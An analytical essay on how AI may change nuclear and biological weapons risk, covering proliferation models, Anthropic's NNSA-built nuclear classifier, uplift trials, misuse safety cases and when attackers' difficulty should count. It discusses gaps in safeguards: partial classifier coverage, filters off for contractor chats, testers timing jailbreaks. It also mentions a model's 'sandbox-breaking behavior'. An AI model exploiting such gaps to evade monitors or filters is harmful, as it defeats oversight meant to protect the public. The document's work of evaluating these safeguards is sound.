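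AI might help most with secrecy, which matters at every stage. Suppose again that each purchase, recruit or failed attempt carries a 5% risk of exposure. A group that needs sixty of them has less than a 5% chance of staying hidden. If good advice cuts the number to forty, the chance rises to about 13%, even though the group has gained no material or equipment. Using a chatbot instead of recruiting an expert also removes one person who might go to the police. However, the company that provides the chatbot might notice what the group is doing, unless the group runs a model on its own computers.

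### How much can advice raise the risk?

In Bunn's model, a group that has the material has a 20% chance of making a workable bomb on the optimistic inputs and a 40% chance on the pessimistic ones. A group without the material has no chance, however good its advice. If AI made every group with the material certain to succeed, the yearly risk would rise by a factor of 5 on the optimistic inputs and 2.5 on the pessimistic ones. These are the largest increases that a higher chance of success could produce in the model.

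AI could also lead more groups to try by making the task look feasible, and the number of groups has no such limit. AI might make theft easier too, so the scarcity of material protects the public only as long as guards and accounting keep it scarce.

A regulator that does not count thieves' lack of skill as a protection is in effect assuming that they already have perfect advice, so a better chatbot gives it no reason to change its estimate.

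States are different because they can make their own material. Advice could help a state design and run the plants that produce it, and perhaps hide them.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025) model that problem mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They compare technologies that help a state develop a weapon in secret, such as AI and advanced manufacturing, with technologies that help others detect it, such as satellites and environmental sampling. Hiding starts with a score of 20 and detection with a score of 50, which reflects the common view that detection is now well ahead.

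The hiding score grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slowing towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in jumps, because governments usually upgrade it after a crisis. It gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. Subtracting the detection score from the hiding score gives the proliferator's lead, and the chance of detection is:

0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × lead))

The 0.10 is the minimum chance of detection, since a proliferator could always get caught. The chance of detection is about 98% when the proliferator is 10 points behind, 55% when the scores are level, and about 12% when the proliferator is 10 points ahead.

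Allison and Herzog also estimate the model's rate of attempts. They assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, which gives 0.05 attempts a year. As a check, they count two programmes that began and came to light between 1991 and 2024, or about 0.06 a year.

They then model three speeds of AI progress, each with and without a detection "moonshot", which adds upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, along with sharper detectors. In another variation, "opportunism", the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold once hiding is far ahead of detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

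| AI progress | Initial doubling time | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Opportunism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected number of 0.40 means a 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt, and 1.44 means a 76% chance.

Detection collapses so quickly once the proliferator takes the lead that the model works almost like a switch. Without opportunism, the expected number of undetected attempts is close to 0.05 attempts a year, times the 90% that escape detection, times the number of years that hiding is ahead. In the transformative case, hiding takes the lead after about thirteen months and keeps it for almost nine years, which gives 0.40. The moonshot barely helps because it delays hiding's lead by only about four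 months.

The moonshot's great success in the limited case also depends on ending the analysis at ten years. By Allison and Herzog's own equation, hiding overtakes detection about four months later unless someone upgrades the detectors again, but they treat that moment as infinitely far off.

### What would reverse the result?

The ceiling on the hiding score matters most. It represents the limits that material and physics place on a secret programme, whatever advice the state has. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings from 100 to 140, but detection never scores above 82 in any scenario, so the hiding score always passes it eventually. If physical limits kept the hiding score below the detection score, detection would stay ahead at any speed of AI progress. Nobody has measured the ceiling, but a state still has to build and run plants, so the ceiling might be lower than Allison and Herzog assume.

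The growth rates are also open to doubt. The 25-month doubling time comes partly from the gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3, and the 7-month figure comes from general AI progress. A system that doubles its skill at software doesn't necessarily double a state's ability to hide an industrial plant. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they did in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that states probably already have people who can use it. That answers the objection well for design and planning, but less well for construction.

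Allison and Herzog suggest security assurances so that fewer states want a nuclear weapon. Fewer attempts would lower the risk even if concealment were more effective than detection. If AI capability doubles faster than about every eight months, they expect security assurances, export controls and limits on the spread of AI models to achieve more than better detectors.

They also say that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. This looks like a mistake. When hiding is far ahead of detection, the higher floor cuts the share of attempts that escape from 90% to 85%, which lowers the risk by about 6%. In their own appendix, lowering the floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by only about a quarter.

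The model would be a poor forecast, and Allison and Herzog don't offer it as one. It also counts every undetected attempt as a success, so it ignores the chance that the engineers fail. It is more useful as an argument about early warning, which the IAEA relies on because conversion times are so short. If AI makes preparations harder to see, governments lose the years of notice that inspectors hoped to give them. The model doesn't cover thieves, who need to hide a workshop and stolen material but not an enrichment plant.

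### Controls written for people and places

Governments already try to keep information about improvised devices away from terrorists. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2013) order restricts a category of weapon data called Sigma 20, which covers "crude, simple, or innovative" designs and ways of making them. The detailed rules are in two appendices that the department doesn't release with the order.

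The order also restricts new design-related work on improvised devices, which staff and contractors may do only at locations the department has designated. This applies to speculative designs that nobody means to build and to descriptions of the procedures terrorists would probably follow. It can also apply to assessments that compare designs and to realistic designs made only to test radiation detectors.

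These controls work because the department knows who its contractors are and can refuse them access. They don't bind a member of the public, or an AI company that has no contract with the department.

An AI system puts more strain on these rules because it can combine open sources without seeing a secret document. Each source may be harmless alone, but the department treats comparing and combining them as sensitive work. The problem is older than AI, but the able physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed nearly three years to produce a design from public information. AI might let fewer or less able people do similar reading and comparing faster.

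To prevent this, a developer's staff would need to recognize a dangerous answer. That requires knowing which facts matter, and much of that knowledge is classified. A full list of facts to block would also be a useful guide for anyone who stole it. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but it takes weapons experts to judge whether it is a security risk.

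### A filter for nuclear conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned to NNSA for that expertise. NNSA staff began testing Claude in a top-secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). About a year later, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations about nuclear topics as concerning or harmless.

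NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, which turned the list into the classifier. Anthropic then had to test the classifier without seeing NNSA's secrets or showing NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, from examples that NNSA provided. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

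In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Those figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. With no false alarms, every error was a missed concerning prompt, and missing 5.2% of those made 3.8% of all labels wrong. That leaves perhaps 80 or 90 harmless prompts, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

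Nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. In an invented example with 100,000 harmless conversations and 10 concerning ones, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten real finds. False alarms occurred in real use when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. Anthropic dealt with them by having another system summarize flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that they were about current events.

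The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is better evidence than the artificial prompts, though Anthropic gives no numbers for it. It is less clear how often the classifier would catch someone trying to avoid it. Anthropic applied it to only part of Claude's traffic and didn't publish the share. If the share were 10%, the chance of catching any one concerning conversation would be below 10%.

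Even with a perfect classifier, the company would learn only that a conversation was concerning. It would need a different sort of test to find out whether Claude's answers would help anyone build a device.

In early 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude.

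### What developers publish about nuclear risk

At least some developers used to publish more about nuclear risk. In 2024, OpenAI had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects probe a version of its o1 model that it hadn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and proliferation, and another 87 that called for expert and tacit knowledge. On the larger set, OpenAI found that the released version of o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%. Multiple-choice questions can show that a model knows a field, but they don't show whether it can help a group solve a workshop problem that comes without a list of possible answers.

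Anthropic's public framework now focuses less on nuclear weapons. Version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a combined threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company had to strengthen its protections if a model passed it. The weapons thresholds in version 3 (2026), which took effect in February, name only chemical and biological weapons. "Weapons development" is one example under another threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, but the company's evaluations for that threshold focus on AI research for now.

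The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 fits this pattern. It lists sections on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but none on nuclear weapons.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If scarce material is the main barrier to a nuclear device, as the National Academies found, then AI advice should matter less than it does for a weapon whose ingredients are easier to get. Anthropic is also badly placed to judge nuclear risk without the government. But if that is the reasoning, Anthropic is relying on others to secure the material, and the public can't see how much danger there would be if that security failed.

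Tests may be continuing in secret despite the missing sections, since an official account of what a model gets right about nuclear weapons would show readers which of its answers to trust. The US government also tests some advanced models before release under a voluntary scheme, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework is confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

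So a nuclear regulator can't find out from the public reports whether AI has made thieves more capable. The NRC or the Energy Department could presumably ask NNSA. A private company that runs a fuel plant would depend on what the government chose to tell it.

### Which credits need another look

AI weakens a credit only if the credit depends on something that advice can change.

| What a regulator might credit | Effect of AI |
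|---|---|
| Enrichment below 20% | Very little for thieves, who would still need an industrial plant to enrich the uranium further |
| Weight, dilution and dose rate | None on the measurements |
| Time to break through a tested barrier | Little on the barrier, but the site should check its alarms against computer attack |
| IAEA conversion times | Little, because the IAEA already assumes a prepared state |
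| A state's lack of secret facilities | Needs rechecking if AI makes them easier to build or hide |
| The difficulty of processing dilute material | Needs rechecking, because it depends partly on skill |
| A group's lack of skill, or the time it needs for assembly | Needs rechecking first |

The fifth row is relevant to a rule already in use. The IAEA allows itself longer to detect missing spent fuel in states with the broader conclusion, because it expects to notice secret preparations for reprocessing. Allison and Herzog's model doesn't show that this expectation is now wrong, but the IAEA should check the expectation when it reviews each state's conclusion.

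The Catawba exemptions are an example of the sixth. NRC staff published no estimate of how long extracting the plutonium would take or who could do it, so there is no public figure to update. If another owner asks for a similar exemption, the staff should at least state what skill they assume the thief lacks and whether AI could supply it.

The Energy Department has a similar problem where sites write their own descriptions of the adversary. An official who approves such a description should ask whether the adversary in it has access to current AI models, because a real adversary almost certainly would.

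The NRC reassesses the threat every twelve months, while Anthropic plans to publish a new risk report every three to six months. Credit given because adversaries lack skill could be out of date well before the next annual review.

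## How should difficulty be counted when judging how much AI helps an attacker?

An AI developer should count a difficulty the attacker still faces only if somebody has measured it, the AI model can't reduce it, and somebody measures it again as models improve. Most of the evidence on how well such difficulties hold up comes from biology, because developers publish far more about biological weapons than about nuclear ones.

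### A ratio and a difference

*Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the expected harm, due to an AI system. Any figure for it needs a baseline, meaning what the attacker could do without the system. Uplift in the chance of success can be expressed as a ratio (the chance with the system divided by the chance without it) or as a difference (the chance with the system minus the chance without it).

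Suppose an attack needs a good plan and then practical work. AI raises the chance of a good plan from 10% to 30% and doesn't help with the practical work, which the developer assumes succeeds 5% of the time. The overall chance of success rises from 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% to 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. If the practical work really succeeds half the time, the overall chance rises from 5% to 15%. (All these figures are invented.)

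| Practical work succeeds | Overall success without AI | Overall success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3 | 1 percentage point |
| 50% of the time | 5% | 15% | 3 | 10 percentage points |
| Always | 10% | 30% | 3 | 20 percentage points |

The chance of completing the practical work cancels out of the ratio between success rates with and without AI. But the risk AI adds is ten times larger when that chance is 50% than when it is 5%. With ten attempts a year, that is one extra successful attack every year instead of one every ten years.

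If a developer reports only that AI triples an attacker's chance of success, readers can't tell how dangerous the model is. A developer who reports that it adds only one percentage point is relying on the 5%, which is credit for the difficulty the attacker faces.

For an estimate of uplift, the cautious choice is to assume an attacker who lacks exactly what the model provides and has everything else. In the example, that would be a skilled technician who is bad at planning. At a plutonium store, by contrast, the cautious assumption is that the thief can do everything. An AI developer that assumed this would conclude that AI adds no risk, because the attacker would already be certain to succeed without it.

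### Compared with what?

Laboratory trials usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Anthropic uses a different baseline for one of the thresholds in its current policy, version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The threshold concerns AI that would let a well-resourced team develop a new biological or chemical weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need. As an example of the baseline, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

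A fixed baseline stops gradual increases in risk from going unnoticed. If five models in a row each make an attacker 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the model before, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance of success by about 3.7.

A developer might also argue that its model adds little risk because an attacker could use a rival's. That may be true, but the rival can say the same, and then nobody is responsible for the risk. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide list on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused and careless ones didn't, the world might be less safe. That worry is reasonable, but it makes it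 more important to publish the uplift against both baselines, a world without advanced AI and the world as it is.

### A safety case and its attacker

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues show how a developer could turn such estimates into a decision. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is below a stated limit. Theirs covers a hypothetical assistant that has safeguards, such as filters and account bans, but could help someone cause large-scale harm if it answered every request.

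They define uplift as a difference in expected yearly harm, the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Each risk is:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage per success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

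Experts estimate most of these quantities. Testers then try to get harmful requests past the safeguards and record how long it takes. The developer adds that time to the attacker's schedule, so the attacker needs longer to reach the same chance of success.

As an invented example, suppose ten people make an attempt each year, and five give up after one month and the other five after six months.

| | Success within one month | Success within six months | Expected successes a year |
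|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 0.15 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.45 successes a year to 0.05. The developer multiplies the remaining uplift by the damage per success and compares the result with its limit.

The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. Each one leaves out something an attacker or the AI might do.

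| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | Attackers who work faster |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed | People who try only because AI makes it look feasible |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers who learn from one another |
| AI affects the risk only through the time needed | Other kinds of help, such as staying hidden |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, whatever the safeguards | Attackers who change their plans |
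| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day | Attackers who would benefit from making more |

The safety case gives the most credit for difficulty in its definition of the attacker, a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its calculation therefore doesn't cover a trained team. It deals with everyone else through a separate claim, supported by expert judgement, that the assistant can't push the risk above the limit in any other way.

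Trained people with state backing use AI models. Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Western Journal's *Anthropic* (2026), the company examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses.

The safety case also contains a race like the one between guards and intruders. If the safeguards suddenly fail, the developer allows itself a month to repair them or restrict access. In a simulation with example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, which leaves two months to spare. The three-month figure gives the developer credit for attackers being slow. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too long if an attacker needed only a few days, but they do not resolve that case.

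They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It still improves on an unexplained verdict of "low risk", because a critic can see which assumption to challenge.

### Can AI teach a novice to do the work?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI gives people practical laboratory skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.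 The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, which would mean that AI slightly reduced the chance of success. But with only nine successes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

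The AI group did better on other measures. When the task was growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

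Even a modest effect on practical work matters because it multiplies the effect on planning. In the invented example, a ratio of 1.4 would raise practical success from 5% to 7%, and overall success with AI from 1.5% to 2.1%. With a ratio at the top of the range, overall success would be about 3.9%, nearly eight times the 0.5% without AI.

The trial offers some support for the idea that people have to learn tacit knowledge by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. People who used AI more didn't do better on the cell task. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in AI, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

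Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of that group to complete all three core tasks, and a panel of experts and forecasters predicted 12%, but fewer did. Informed people therefore overestimated one barrier and underestimated another in the same study. An expert's guess that practical work succeeds 5% of the time could easily be wrong by a large factor.

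AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

Before the laboratory trial, many people had only scores like these as evidence. One of the trial's researchers recalls, in a post published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's results suggest that such scores exaggerate what a novice can do in the laboratory with AI help.

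Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success proves that the barrier can be overcome but doesn't show how many others fail. He did it in 2011, without a chatbot, so the case is evidence about what people can do without AI. If determined people succeed at practical work more often than developers assume, AI help with planning adds more risk than developers think.

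A real group could exceed the trial's 5.2%. The participants worked in four-hour sessions and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, while a real group could work, study and seek help for as long as it liked. But a real group would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied in the trial. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

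### What trained people get from current models

Anthropic's tests of its newest models focus on people who are already skilled. In September 2026, Anthropic published expert ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

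Another exercise tested something close to the cautious case, a person with general skill who lacks specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise had only five teams, but it suggests that the model can supply much of the specialist knowledge a trained generalist lacks.

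The model was less reliable at supplying judgement. It made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and overstated how well its plans would work. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. How much the model helps therefore depends on the user's skill, and a developer who tests only novices will underestimate the uplift to more skilled users.

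An earlier trial also produced better plans that still contained errors. *Section 2*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores in a virology exercise of 0.27 for participants without AI and 0.68 for the best-performing AI group. Participants using that model still averaged 4.3 critical errors.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a new set of 16-hour exercises using Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. At eight hours per working day, 15 days is 120 hours of work done in 16, a ratio of 7.5.

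A saving in time is more useful than a test score for a safety case built on time, though graders estimated this saving rather than measuring people working without AI. None of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold for new weapons but complains that nobody has said what score would have crossed it. This is a serious weakness, because a pass mark set after the results are in does little to restrain a decision.

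### Safeguards against an unconfirmed danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for earlier models. It called this precautionary because it had not established that the model needed them. Test scores had risen so far that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons.

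Anthropic had little choice under version 2.2 of its policy, then in force, which allowed it to keep the lighter safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The company had to justify lighter protection, as a state must under IAEA guidance if it wants to leave an adversary out of its threat assessment.

The case for precaution rested partly on ignorance, but the possible harm was also very large, and the new safeguards against misuse were narrow, so they burdened ordinary users fairly little. Hong and colleagues later included models from the Opus 4 series in their trial and found only a modest benefit for novices, so the precaution looks somewhat less necessary in hindsight. But their range of estimates still includes more than a doubling, and nobody had the results in May.

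Anthropic has since treated its leading models as having passed the threshold for helping people make known weapons. Whether a model has passed the threshold for new weapons is now harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

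The company reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September but again restricted a wider range of biology research. This is a sensible way to handle a close call. The company counts attackers' lack of expertise as a barrier in its formal finding but relies on it much less when choosing safeguards.

The wording of the threshold also gives credit for difficulty. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May to track the threat of concern more closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi objects that the new version covers only AI's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. A model that raised the risk in another way, for example by letting a team test many more ideas, might never cross the threshold.

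OpenAI faced a similar choice over cyberattacks. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

Developers can find out fairly quickly whether this sort of caution is needed for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. No one can safely run a complete test of a biological or nuclear attack, so developers will always have to estimate part of the practical difficulty, and they need a rule for deciding when to count that part.

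### When should a barrier count?

A developer should measure difficulty by testing people who resemble the attackers on the actual work, with a comparison group that has no AI. It should also check that the barriers it counts are in place. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters Anthropic relied on to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous users, but a risk estimate that assumed the filters were always on was wrong.

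**The difficulty counted should be independent of the model.** A shortage of plutonium meets this condition, because advice can't create plutonium. Ignorance of how to plan an attack plainly doesn't. A lack of laboratory skill is in between, since AI seems to help with it a little.

Assessors should multiply the chances of getting past each barrier only if the barriers are independent. The few attackers who can defeat a model's safeguards may also be the ones who can do the practical work, so multiplying the average chances makes success look too unlikely, as it does for the steps of a nuclear plot.

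**Credit for difficulty should be rechecked as models improve.** Hong and colleagues used models from the summer of 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Repeating an old test may not be enough. Axios quotes Anthropic's August risk report as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When every new model gets close to full marks, the developer needs a harder test, and the credit should lapse until it has one.

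| Barrier | Has anyone measured it? | Can AI lower it? | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of nuclear material | Yes, operators and inspectors count the material | Not directly, though AI might help a thief | Yes, while guards and accounting keep it scarce |
| A novice's lack of laboratory skill | Yes, in one large trial with 2025 models | A little, in that trial | Only in part, until someone repeats the trial |
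| A trained team's lack of specialist knowledge | Only through small exercises and expert ratings | Yes | No |
| The two-week minimum for an attempt | No, it is an assumption | Yes, because AI saves time | No |
| Safeguards on the model | Yes, if testers keep trying to defeat them | Possibly | Yes, wherever they are actually running |

A developer that can't count a barrier can still estimate the added risk, much as a nuclear regulator can, by using the highest plausible probability that an attacker succeeds at the practical steps. If that risk is too high, the developer can strengthen a safeguard it controls, such as restrictions on access to the model.

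### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the store, so an inspector who counts the items there has a fair chance of noticing. An AI model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which a thief can copy without changing the original, so counting would not detect the theft.

Police might recover stolen plutonium, but nobody can recall copied model weights or prove that the last copy is gone. Filters and account bans on the developer's own servers don't restrain someone who runs a stolen copy elsewhere, so they can't be credited after a theft. Anthropic's policy accordingly treats theft of the weights as a separate route to catastrophe, alongside ordinary use of its products.

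While the weights stay secure, though, a developer has more control than a nuclear site does after a theft. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its safeguards every day and can restrict access for everyone at once, whereas nobody can disable stolen plutonium remotely.

Protection also burdens different people in the two cases. Guards at a plutonium store inconvenience the staff, whereas a filter on a general AI model affects anyone whose honest question looks suspicious. Honest questions are especially hard to tell from dangerous ones in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter might have trouble telling that project from an attempt to make a poison.

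In August 2026, Anthropic changed its Fable 5 model to block about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The aim was to stop blocking harmless requests, and work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model.

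The consequences of giving no credit for difficulty weaken the case for doing so. At a plutonium store, refusing credit for an unknown capability means paying for more guards. An AI developer that refused all credit for the difficulty of laboratory work might have to block a large part of biology for everyone, including people working on vaccines.

Vetting users lets a developer assume a capable attacker among the public without treating every biologist as one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same underlying model offered in two forms: Fable, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos, with fewer, for organizations that apply and pass a check. Nuclear sites similarly clear their staff before letting them near the material. Vetting will probably suit a large company better than a student or a small laboratory, and it depends on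 the developer judging applicants correctly.
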